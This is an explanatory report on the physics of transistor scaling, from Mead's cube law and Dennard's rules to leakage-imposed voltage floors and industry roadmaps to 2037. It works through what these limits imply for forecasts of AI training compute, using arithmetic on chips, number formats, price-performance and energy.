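# Physical limits on chip efficiency and what they mean for forecasts of AI training compute

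## How chip efficiency enters a forecast of training compute

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. During training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large body of examples. Researchers track training compute because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, and fairly predictably. Governments are also interested in it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing hardware is easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

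Many people who forecast the size of the largest future training runs assume that chips will keep doing more arithmetic per dollar and per joule. For decades, chip makers achieved these gains mainly by shrinking transistors, but transistors cannot shrink forever. How much this limit matters for a forecast depends on how chip efficiency enters the calculation and what other factors it includes.

### Transistors, operations and number formats

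A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two other terminals. A few transistors wired together can produce an output that is on only if both inputs are on, and thousands can multiply two numbers. A chip is a piece of silicon that holds a great many such circuits, along with memory and wiring. Nearly all chips today use a transistor technology called CMOS.

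The example chip below is the H100, a data-centre processor from the chip designer Nvidia. It is a GPU, a type of chip first designed for graphics that suits AI because it performs many multiplications at once. It has 80 billion transistors, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but the H100 is still used as a unit of computing capacity. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts the largest known AI data centre at 1.5 million "H100-equivalents".

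Arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data defines one FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. "Floating-point" refers to the way computers store the numbers, in a binary version of scientific notation. FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the number per second. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running sum, which counts as two FLOP.

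A chip's speed depends on its number format, which sets how many bits (zeros or ones) represent each number. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP4 uses four. FP4 has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the digits, so it can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less energy. In slides from January 2026, the computer scientist John Hennessy of Stanford University lists 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a 16-bit multiplication and 3.7 for a 32-bit one. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, 8-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, and 4-bit arithmetic runs four to six times as fast.

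*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit numbers on 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Each block of 16 numbers shared a scale factor, which adjusted the range of the 4-bit values to fit that block. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a matching model trained in 8 bits, though it did slightly worse at coding. The engineers had to keep about 16% of the model's linear layers, where most of the multiplication happens, in 16 bits, because training failed when all of them used 4. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, October 2026) compared training recipes on models of up to 30 billion parameters and noted that many promising ones remain untested beyond small models and short runs. New formats also spread slowly. Epoch AI's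 *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) found that FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of the models in its data.

The usual rules for counting training compute ignore number formats. In its guidelines for AI developers, the European Commission (2025) counts all operations equally whatever their precision, and Epoch AI does the same in its database. A developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 can therefore double a run's training compute on the same chips in the same time. Most of that gain seems to be real. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, observes that at an equal number of FLOP, a model trained in FP32 does only marginally better than one trained in FP16. But such gains are limited, because after the two halvings from 16 bits to four, only two more remain before a number is a single bit.

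### Two ways to calculate training compute

One can calculate training compute from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that a chip achieves. It falls well below 100% because data takes time to move through memory and between chips, and some calculations must wait for the results of others. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and the Joint Research Centre gives a wider range of 20–60%.

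NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion FP16 operations per second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which half the numbers in each small group are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training does not use sparsity, so the relevant figure is half as large, about 989 trillion, or nearly 10^15 FLOP/s.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so:

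10^4 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 s ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The training run for Meta's language model Llama 3 405B shows that these inputs are realistic. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s, at a utilisation of 38–43%. At the 400 trillion FLOP/s that each chip achieved in the main configuration, the full cluster would finish in about 67 days if it ran without interruption.

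Estimates based on hardware can be checked independently using the model's parameter count and the number of tokens it was trained on. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The Joint Research Centre compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%. Errors of this size are tolerable in forecasts that span several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

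The other calculation starts from money:

training compute = money spent × operations bought per dollar

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat hardware price-performance as the function that converts an investment into a compute budget, and algorithmic efficiency as a separate function that converts that budget into model performance. Better algorithms can therefore produce a better model from the same number of FLOP, even if chips stop improving.

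Price-performance usually means FLOP/s per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a round price of $30,000 for an H100. At that price, one dollar buys about 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^18 FLOP over a year of running at peak. Calculating how many operations a dollar buys in an actual training run also requires the chip's utilisation and its working life, since the company will use the chip again after the run.

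The number of operations a dollar buys depends heavily on how the hardware cost is counted. The 10,000 chips in the example cost $300 million. If the training run is charged the whole purchase price, a dollar buys about 1.2 × 10^17 operations. If we assume for illustration that the chips last four years, and charge the run only for its 100 days, the hardware cost falls to about $20 million. A dollar then buys 1.7 × 10^18 operations, fifteen times as many, with the same hardware and model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses the second method, called amortisation, to estimate cost growth, and also counts energy and staff. Networking, cooling and power equipment add to the cost of a large cluster.

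### How growth rates combine

Both formulas hold by definition, so a forecast also needs a growth rate for each term. Since the terms multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. If the number of chips in the largest runs grows by a factor of 1.7 a year, training time by 1.5 and chip speed by 1.4, training compute grows by a factor of 1.7 × 1.5 × 1.4 ≈ 3.6 a year. These three factors are close to what Epoch AI estimated for the largest runs since 2018.

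If chips stop getting faster while the other two trends continue, growth falls to 1.7 × 1.5 ≈ 2.6 times a year. After five years the largest run is about 110 times its starting size, instead of about 580 times. That is smaller by a factor of 5.4, but training compute still rises by two orders of magnitude. In practice the other trends would probably change too. A company might buy more chips to compensate, or it might decide that a larger run was no longer worth the money.

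Writers express growth in several ways, so equal rates can look different. A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by log10(g) orders of magnitude a year, and its doubling time in years is log10(2), about 0.301, divided by that number. For example, fourfold growth a year is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every six months. The table converts the pace of Moore's law and three rates from Epoch AI's dashboard.

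| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip under Moore's law | 1.41× | 24 months | 0.15 | 5.7× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 | 7.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 98× |
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |

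The last column shows how differences in yearly growth compound. A growth factor of 5× a year is a little over three times a factor of 1.49×, but over five years it leads to an increase more than 400 times as large. Improvements in price-performance alone could not have produced anything like the recent growth in training compute, so developers must have spent much more on each run.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law or rule applies to a model. The threshold stays fixed while training budgets and operations per dollar grow, so their growth rates also determine how soon a developer can cross it and how many models end up above it.

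### Transistors per chip, operations per joule and operations per dollar

Chip progress can be measured by transistor count, energy efficiency or price-performance, and these need not improve together. Moore's law, the best-known measure, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a chip performs per joule, and price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys. All three rose together for several decades because smaller transistors were cheaper and used far less energy per switch. Under Dennard scaling, the rules that Robert Dennard of IBM formulated in 1974, voltage shrinks in proportion to transistor size, and the energy per switch then falls with the cube of the transistor's length. Mead's cube law is an informal name for this relation, not an established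 one.

If a chip maker doubles the number of transistors on a chip without reducing the energy each one uses, the new chip can do twice the work but draws twice the power, so operations per joule stay the same. In practice, efficiency has improved, but more slowly than peak performance. Hennessy's slides describe peak FLOP/s as the easiest feature to keep scaling and note that FLOP/s per watt lags behind.

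Lower-precision number formats can also raise efficiency without new transistors. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in FP16 and about 2 × 10^15 in FP8, within the same 700-watt limit. That is 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule in FP16 and 2.8 × 10^12 in FP8. A figure for energy efficiency therefore means little without the number format.

Training compute also equals energy used × operations per joule, so operations per joule become decisive when electricity is the scarce input. In the example, 10,000 chips at 700 watts draw 7 megawatts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to include the rest of the servers and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 14 megawatts, or 33 gigawatt-hours over the 100 days. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $3.3 million, compared with $20 million for the use of the chips. A gain in energy efficiency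 would therefore save little money on such a run. It mainly helps a company that cannot get a larger power connection, because the company can do more computing with the same supply.

Price-performance depends on factors outside transistor physics, such as manufacturing cost and the seller's profit margin. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same power but costs twice as much, operations per joule double while operations per dollar stay the same. Price-performance can also stay flat for a while and then jump. Epoch AI found that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips hardly changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell.

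## Mead's cube law and how it is derived

In 1965 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published the trend in transistors per chip that became Moore's law. About two years later he asked Carver Mead how far the trend could go. Mead was an electrical engineer at the California Institute of Technology who consulted for Fairchild and studied electron tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons leak through very thin insulators. Moore asked whether tunnelling would limit how small a transistor could be, and Mead said that it certainly would. Moore then asked what the smallest size was. Mead recalls in Fairbairn's *Carver Mead Oral History* (2009) that he didn't know and had to work it out.

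A thin insulating layer separates a transistor's gate from the silicon below, and if it is too thin, current tunnels through it. At the time, this layer was about 100 nanometres thick. Mead (2024) says in *A Personal Journey Through the Information Revolution* that his group had already measured 3-nanometre insulators that leaked only a little. That left room to make transistors about 30 times shorter and fit about 1,000 times as many in the same area.

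Mead also worked out how shrinking transistors would affect their speed and power use, and presented the result at a workshop in 1968. If the voltage was reduced along with the transistor's size, the transistor would become faster and use less power, and the chip as a whole would run no hotter. Most of the audience thought he must be wrong. Engineers had published many reasons why small transistors would fail, including that cosmic rays would disrupt anything below about 10 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) and that densely packed chips would melt. Moore later described the industry as exploiting "a violation of Murphy's Law", in a talk kept by the Science History Institute.

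In a 2020 interview with the historian David Zierler, Mead said that computation per unit of energy grows as the cube of the scaling. The writer Kevin Kelly gave the law its popular wording in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, an essay on his blog, The Technium: "The efficiency of the chip would increase by the cube of the scale's reduction." Kelly also calls the benefits "exponential", but they grew exponentially only over time, and only because chip makers kept shrinking transistors by a similar factor every few years. Engineers usually call the cube law Dennard scaling or constant-field scaling.

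### The derivation

Current in a transistor flows through a short strip of silicon called the channel, from a terminal called the source to one called the drain. The gate lies above the channel. Together with the insulator between them, gate and channel form a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. When one transistor switches another, it charges or discharges the second one's gate. Each full cycle of charging and discharging turns a fixed amount of electrical energy into heat:

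energy per cycle = C × V²

C is the capacitance, the charge stored per volt, and V is the supply voltage. Lecture slides by Kogge (2011), in *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, show that half of this energy is lost while the gate charges and the other half while it discharges.

Now divide every dimension by a scale factor S, so that S = 2 means half the length. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area (width W times length L) divided by the thickness t of the insulator:

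C ∝ W × L / t, which changes by (1/S × 1/S) / (1/S) = 1/S

If the voltage also falls to 1/S of its old value, V² falls to 1/S², and therefore:

energy per cycle changes by 1/S × 1/S² = 1/S³

Only one of the three factors of S comes from making the transistor smaller, and the other two come from lowering the voltage. The wires between transistors follow the same rule, because their capacitance is proportional to their length.

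An electron's speed depends on the electric field along the channel, which is the voltage divided by the channel's length. Voltage and length both shrink by a factor of S, so the field stays the same and electrons cross a shorter channel at the same speed. The remaining results follow by multiplication.

| Quantity | How it is calculated | Change | With S = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switching cycle | capacitance × voltage² | 1/S³ | one eighth |
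| Delay | channel length ÷ electron speed | 1/S | half |
| Area per transistor | length × width | 1/S² | a quarter |
| Power per transistor | energy per cycle × cycles per second | 1/S² | a quarter |
| Power per unit area | power ÷ area | 1 | unchanged |

Some accounts of scaling use a cube law and others a square law because energy and power fall at different rates. The smaller transistor uses 1/S³ as much energy per cycle but can complete S times as many cycles per second, so its power falls only to 1/S² of the original. At the old clock speed, power would also fall to 1/S³.

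Suppose a transistor drives a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (10^-15 farads) at 5 volts and completes a billion cycles per second. Each cycle uses 25 femtojoules, so the transistor draws 25 microwatts. Halving its dimensions reduces the capacitance to 0.5 femtofarads and the supply to 2.5 volts, so each cycle uses about 3.1 femtojoules. At two billion cycles per second, the smaller transistor draws 6.25 microwatts. Four of them fit in the space of the old one. Together they draw the same 25 microwatts but complete eight billion cycles per second instead of one billion.

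Mead used the same factor of two in his 1968 talk. Four times as many transistors running at twice the speed give eight times the computation from the same area of silicon and the same power. He told Zierler that price-performance also improves with the cube. That claim also assumes that a square centimetre of finished silicon costs no more when its transistors are smaller.

In practice, the industry moved in smaller steps. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives 1.4 as the typical scale factor between generations. Each step doubles the number of transistors per unit area and cuts the energy per cycle by a factor of about 2.8. Constant power per unit area also addressed the fear that chips would melt. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without it,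 because adding transistors would eventually have produced more heat than anyone could remove.

### The conditions, and Dennard's rules

The cube law fails if the voltage does not shrink with the transistor. With the supply fixed at 5 volts, halving the dimensions only halves the energy per cycle, instead of cutting it to an eighth. The chip can also run hotter. In Kogge's table for constant voltage, shrinking the dimensions by a factor of S makes transistors S² times faster, and power per unit area rises by S³ if the chip uses all of that speed. For S = 2, that is eight times the heat from the same area. Chip makers can choose whether to lower the voltage, and in the late 1980s and early 1990s the industry stayed at 5 volts to suit the systems around the chips.

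A lower supply voltage is not enough by itself, because the transistor must still turn on and off properly. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, gave engineers at IBM and elsewhere a recipe with three parts:

- Divide all dimensions by the scale factor, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the insulator.
- Divide all voltages by the same factor.
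- Multiply the doping by the same factor. Doping is the concentration of impurity atoms that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts.

The heavier doping keeps the source and drain electrically separate. A depletion region, which has almost no mobile charge, surrounds each of them. If the two regions meet under the gate, current can flow even when the gate should block it, a failure called punch-through. Lower voltage and heavier doping shrink these regions in proportion to the channel.

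Under the scaling rules in Dennard's 1974 paper, power per circuit falls with the square of the scale factor, and delay falls with the factor itself. Energy is power multiplied by delay, so it falls with the cube of the factor, as Mead's law states.

To test the rules, the IBM team built transistors at two sizes, a factor of five apart. The larger design, typical of commercial products, had a 5-micrometre channel and a 100-nanometre insulator, and the smaller had a 1-micrometre channel and a 20-nanometre insulator. When the team divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its measured curves closely matched the smaller one's. The team thought the exact match in current was partly luck, since they were unsure of the channel lengths. More accurate measurements showed electrons moving about 10% less easily in the heavily doped silicon. The experiment confirmed how single transistors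 behave, but the 125-fold saving in energy per cycle that follows from a factor of five was a projection for whole circuits.

Dennard and colleagues also identified two things that do not scale. The first is wire delay. Thinner wires have more resistance, so signals on a shortened wire take as long as before, while the transistors at either end get faster. The second is how sharply a transistor turns off. Just below the voltage at which it switches on, a little current still leaks through, and how quickly this leakage falls as the voltage drops further depends on temperature, not size. A transistor with a lower switching voltage therefore leaks more when it is off. The team considered cooling the chip in proportion, but concluded that designers of room-temperature electronics would have to accept the leakage, which later helped end the fall in voltages.

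The cube law also describes the energy needed to switch one transistor, not the energy of a FLOP. One multiplication involves thousands of transistors, and its inputs have to travel from memory. If a manufacturer shrinks an entire circuit without redesigning it, the energy per FLOP also falls with the cube of the feature size. Otherwise, the energy per FLOP depends on the circuit's design as well as its transistors.

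Several people share credit for the idea. The Computer History Museum's *1974* traces it to a 1962 analysis by Thomas Stanley at the electronics company RCA, followed in 1972 by papers from both Mead's group and Dennard's. It says the 1974 paper was the one that caught the industry's attention. Mead remembers that Dennard asked thoughtful questions at the 1968 workshop and presented his own version a year later. Dennard (1981) writes that IBM organised his group's effort in 1970. The evidence that Mead had the full result in 1968 is his own recollection and a slide he says he used at the talk.

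### The smallest transistor, as of 1972

Mead and his student Bruce Hoeneisen eventually answered Moore's question in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics* (Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972), where they examined each physical effect that might stop a transistor from working as it shrank. They considered punch-through, electrical breakdown of the gate insulator and of the silicon around the drain, and random variation in the number of doping atoms. For whole circuits, they also considered heat and the tendency of strong currents to carry away the metal of the wires.

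Two of these effects, punch-through and breakdown of the gate insulator, set the minimum size. The channel has to be at least about twice as long as a depletion region is thick, or the transistor punches through. Heavier doping makes the depletion region thinner, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to turn the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the insulator. The silicon dioxide insulator could not be thinner than about 5 nanometres because of tunnelling. Under these constraints, the smallest workable transistor had a channel of about 0.15 micrometres and a supply of 0.7 volts. These sizes were expected to be correct within a factor of two.

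The 0.7-volt floor applied only to a transistor of minimum size. The best insulator thickness falls with the voltage, and at 0.7 volts it reached the 5-nanometre limit. A designer could use a lower voltage with lighter doping, but the channel then had to be longer.

Random variation came close to setting the limit instead. The target was an 80% chance that, on a chip with a million transistors, no transistor's switching voltage would be off by more than about 20%. To meet it, a small cube of silicon in each transistor, half a channel length on each side, had to contain about 170 doping atoms on average. In the smallest transistor analyzed, the cube contained about that many.

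The heat a chip would give off depended on its type of circuit. At 2 volts and 10 million cycles per second, a chip densely packed with circuits that draw current only while switching, as CMOS circuits do, would give off 0.71 watts per square centimetre. A chip packed with circuits that also draw current between switches would give off 2,000 watts per square centimetre. CMOS later became the standard technology.

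Hoeneisen and Mead predicted densities of 10^7 to 10^8 transistors per square centimetre, with about 3 × 10^7 for 2-volt logic and 10^8 for read-only memory. Their limit on transistors per chip was about a thousand times what chips then held, and they noted that the industry would reach it within a decade if the number kept doubling every year.

### What happened to the density and voltage limits

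The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. That is about 10^10 per square centimetre, or 100 to 1,000 times the range given in 1972. On average, each transistor and its share of the wiring occupy a square about 0.1 micrometres on a side, which is narrower than the shortest channel Hoeneisen and Mead thought possible.

Hoeneisen and Mead's 1972 paper covers only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide, "as we know them today", and does not claim to find an ultimate limit. Engineers later changed nearly every part of that design. Some of the changes were small. *Room temperature 0.1 µm CMOS technology with 11.8 ps gate delay* (1993), from Bell Labs, reports working 0.1-micrometre transistors on ordinary silicon, with doping that varied with depth, whereas the 1972 calculation assumed uniform doping. *Intel’s 0.25 Micron,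 2.0Volts Logic Process Technology* (1998) describes a commercial process with a 4.1-nanometre gate insulator, already below the 5-nanometre limit. The 1972 calculation gives 14 nanometres at that process's 2 volts. Part of the difference is a safety margin, since Hoeneisen and Mead arbitrarily allowed only half the electric field at which they expected problems.

Manufacturers later replaced silicon dioxide with insulators that give the same capacitance in a thicker layer, which reduces tunnelling. They also turned the channel on its edge, like a fin, so that the gate could wrap around several sides of it. This gives the gate better control of the channel, so the source and drain can sit closer together without punch-through. The H100 uses transistors of this kind.

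The industry took much longer to reach the predicted density than the 1972 growth rate implied. An industry roadmap in Kogge's slides lists microprocessors at 26 million transistors per square centimetre in 2000 and 97 million in 2005. Hoeneisen and Mead therefore underestimated how far transistors could shrink, and they extrapolated a growth rate that was too high.

The voltage floor has proved much more accurate. The same roadmap, from 2013, shows the supply voltage of fast processors falling from 1.8 volts in 2000 to 1.0 in 2010, and projects 0.7 volts for both 2022 and 2024. In these figures, transistor density rises almost 500-fold between 2000 and 2022, a scale factor of about 22. Dennard's rules would have reduced the voltage by the same factor, to about 0.08 volts.

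However, the 0.7-volt figure held because of the leakage that Dennard's team had described. Hoeneisen and Mead's 1972 paper had derived it from the 5-nanometre limit on the insulator, which the industry passed in the 1990s while chips still ran at about 2 volts. Taur (2002), in an IBM journal, explains the leakage in terms of the thermal voltage, which measures how much energy electrons have from heat alone. The thermal voltage is about 0.026 volts at room temperature and does not shrink with the transistor. As the operating voltage gets closer to it, more electrons cross from source to drain when the transistor is supposed to be off.

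The two outcomes suggest that a predicted limit is more likely to last if it does not depend on a particular design. The minimum channel length depended on the insulator, the doping and the shape of the gate, all of which engineers could change. Thermal energy is the same in any material at a given temperature, so a better insulator does not remove it. Thermal energy affects every transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier to electrons, as CMOS transistors do. The two cases also show that an incomplete argument can produce a correct number, so it helps to check the reasoning behind a limit as well as its value.

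Many other predictions of the end of Moore's law have failed. The Technium lists forecasts by IBM scientists in 1978 and 1988 that the law had ten years left, and one by Moore himself that it would stop at 250 nanometres, a size the industry passed in 1997. These failures are a reason to doubt any particular end date for shrinking, but they are little evidence about voltage, where progress did slow down.

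Mead puts more weight on people than on physics. In Courtland's *Q&A*, an *IEEE Spectrum* interview, he says that Moore's law describes how humans behave. He argues that such progress takes a huge effort by many skilled people, who will make that effort only if they believe it can succeed. He told Fairbairn that in the 1960s the widespread belief in an early limit had discouraged work on better manufacturing equipment. From the 1990s, the industry's shared roadmap encouraged this work because it specified what every supplier should deliver and by when. Moore called the result more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

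Kelly doubts that belief can explain all of it, because the density of magnetic disks grew exponentially from 1956, long before anyone called the trend a law. But his history of disks shows that companies can change the rate of progress. IBM led the field with gains of about 25% a year until competitors began to catch up, then raised its target to 60%. By the late 1990s the industry was improving by more than 100% a year. If the pace depends this much on spending, chip progress could also slow because companies decide that the next step costs too much, even where physics would still allow it.

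## Why shrinking transistors no longer brings cubic gains

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers lowered the supply voltage as they shrank transistors, though more slowly than Dennard's rules required. *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, an essay by Intel engineers, reports that the voltage fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to 1.2 volts around 2005. Makers of PC processors wanted speed above all, so they shrank dimensions faster than voltages, and power per unit area rose gradually. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) recounts that Intel abruptly cancelled a 4-gigahertz (4 billion cycles per second) processor in 2004 because it would have needed awkward cooling. The industry had forecast 10 gigahertz for a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4.

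### Why the voltage stopped falling

The gate turns a transistor off by raising an energy barrier, but a few electrons always have enough heat energy to cross it. Each time the barrier rises by one thermal voltage (0.026 volts at room temperature), the number that cross falls by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold drop therefore takes 2.3 thermal voltages, or about 60 millivolts. Real transistors need somewhat more, because only part of the change in gate voltage reaches the barrier. The minimum also rises with temperature, to 69 millivolts at the 75°C that Frank and Edwards (2023) assume for an H100 in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*.

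The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor switches on. Below the threshold, the current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts. A transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts therefore leaks at least 1/100,000 of its threshold current when its gate is at zero. Halving the threshold to 0.15 volts raises this minimum to about 1/300 of the threshold current, roughly 300 times as much leakage. Dennard's rules require this halving when S = 2.

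Small leakage currents add up across billions of transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites leakage of about 10 nanoamps per transistor. At 0.65 volts, the 80 billion transistors in an H100 would waste 520 watts, about three-quarters of the chip's power limit, before doing any computation. Lowering the threshold voltage by 60 millivolts would raise that to 5,200 watts.

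Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that put leakage at under 2% of a processor's energy use, although the industry's roadmap had projected in the early 2000s that leakage would soon use more power than computing. Chip makers avoided that outcome largely by no longer lowering the threshold voltage, so chips still need a higher supply voltage than they otherwise would.

The threshold limits how far the supply voltage can fall, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (2025) reproduces the industry's 2025 targets for dense circuits, which are a supply of 0.65 volts and a threshold of 0.28 volts. That leaves 0.37 volts to drive current. Cutting the supply to 0.4 volts would save 62% of the switching energy but leave only 0.12 volts above the threshold.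 The circuit would switch much more slowly and so leak for longer during each calculation.

Markov puts the lower limit on supply voltage at around 0.2 volts and reports that circuits running near or below the threshold voltage may use 100 times less energy. But these circuits are slow, so a company training an AI model would need many more chips to finish in the same time. The industry's targets lower the supply voltage only to 0.6 volts in 2031, with no further reduction by 2037.

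### From the cube to the first power

Two of the three factors of S in the cube law came from lowering the voltage. With the voltage fixed, energy per cycle falls only by a factor of S, which is about 1.4 for a typical generation, instead of S³, or about 2.8. Over five generations, energy per cycle falls about 5.7-fold at fixed voltage, compared with about 180-fold under the cube law.

Heat also becomes a problem again, because a chip with S² times as many transistors, each using 1/S as much energy per cycle, gives off S times as much heat even at the same clock speed. Designers responded by splitting work among several slower processor cores at lower voltages and by leaving parts of the chip idle at any moment ("dark silicon").

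Even a gain proportional to S is hard to achieve. The fixed-voltage rule counts only the capacitance between a transistor's gate and channel. The gate also stores charge against the metal contacts beside it, and this unwanted capacitance does not shrink in proportion. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update* reports that the unwanted capacitance is already larger than the capacitance over the channel, and that the ratio is rising.

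The fixed-voltage rule applies to wires too. Their capacitance is about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which Ho and colleagues find has not improved meaningfully over the last one to two decades, so charging and discharging one millimetre of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 98 femtojoules. They put an entire FP16 operation at roughly 150 femtojoules, so moving a bit a few millimetres can use more energy than the arithmetic.

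Halving a wire's length halves the energy it uses, but many wires do not get shorter when transistors shrink. If designers use smaller transistors to fit more circuits onto a chip of the same size, a wire that crosses the whole chip stays the same length. Thin wires also have high resistance, so designers add repeaters, small circuits that strengthen the signal along the way. According to Markov, wires and repeaters use 30–60% of the energy in conventional chips, and repeaters make up 50–80% of all the logic gates in fast ones.

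### The industry roadmap to 2037

Gate pitch, the distance from one transistor's gate to the next, is a better measure of a transistor's size than the dimensions of any single part. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2022 Update* (2022) projects that it will fall from 48 nanometres in 2022 to 38 by 2037. According to the 2020 edition, it would stop there because a gate much shorter than 12 nanometres would lose control of the channel, and the metal contact beside it needs about 14 nanometres. Insulating spacers fill the rest of the pitch.

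The scale factor over those 15 years is 48/38 = 1.26. The two rules give:

- cube law: 1.26³ ≈ 2.0 times less energy per switch
- fixed voltage: 1.26 times less

Frank and Edwards calculate from the 2022 roadmap that efficiency improves by a factor of 2.03 by 2037. This is almost exactly the cube law's figure, but only by coincidence. Under Dennard's rules the supply voltage would fall from 0.7 volts to 0.55, but the industry's target is 0.6. That smaller cut improves efficiency by a factor of 1.36, and the shorter pitch brings the total to 1.7. The rest has to come from design changes, such as building each logic gate from fewer or narrower transistors.

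Doubling in 15 years is slow. It amounts to less than 5% a year, whereas a single generation under the cube law brought more than a doubling. The 2020 roadmap's target is over 30% less energy per switch with each new generation, but its forecast is an average reduction of about 11%.

Transistor density grows much faster than efficiency in these projections, because manufacturers start to stack circuits in layers. Frank and Edwards estimate that using all the extra transistors at full speed would raise throughput per unit area about 14.6 times and heat about eightfold. A 700-watt GPU would then give off 5,600 watts. To keep the heat constant, a designer would have to slow a 3.18-gigahertz processor to 440 megahertz, and throughput would only double.

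A newer roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the main chip makers, shows a similar trend. According to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, gate pitch falls from 48 nanometres today to 42 in about 2030, stays there for several years, and reaches 39 in 2038. Over the same period, the height of a standard cell, the building block of logic circuits, falls from 132 nanometres to 50. The area of a cell therefore shrinks by a factor of 3.2, which doubles density about every seven years. Most of the reduction comes from the height, which falls as designers remove wiring tracks and stack transistors.

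### Node names, memory cells and new transistor designs

Chip makers call each manufacturing generation a node and name it after a length, such as "3 nm" or "2 nm". The names once described real dimensions, but no part of a "2 nm" chip has to measure 2 nanometres. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls them industry marketing, useful only as labels for generations. In the 2018 roadmap targets listed in *Negative Capacitance Enables FinFET Scaling Beyond 3nm Node* (2020), the gate is 18 nanometres long at the "5" node and 12 at the "1.5" node. The number in the name shrinks by a factor of 3.3, but the gate length shrinks by a factor of only 1.5. Applying the cube law to the names would predict a 37-fold energy saving, while even the gate lengths would give only a 3.4-fold saving.

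The names are also inconsistent between companies. Tom's Hardware lists a gate pitch of 50 nanometres for Intel's nominally 1.8-nanometre 18A process, but 45 nanometres for N3, an older 3-nanometre process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

SRAM, a chip's fast working memory, shrinks less than logic. It usually stores each bit in a cell of six transistors. Designers have shrunk logic cells by using fewer fins (thin upright channels) per transistor and by placing contacts on top of the transistors instead of beside them. The densest memory cells already have one fin per transistor, so they shrink mainly when fins and gates move closer together, and that has slowed. Random variation between transistors also makes memory cells harder to shrink, because a cell holds its bit reliably only if its transistors are well matched. The slowdown matters for AI chips, which keep data close to the arithmetic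 circuits to save energy. Memory takes up 44% of the area of TPU v2, an AI chip that Google introduced in 2017.

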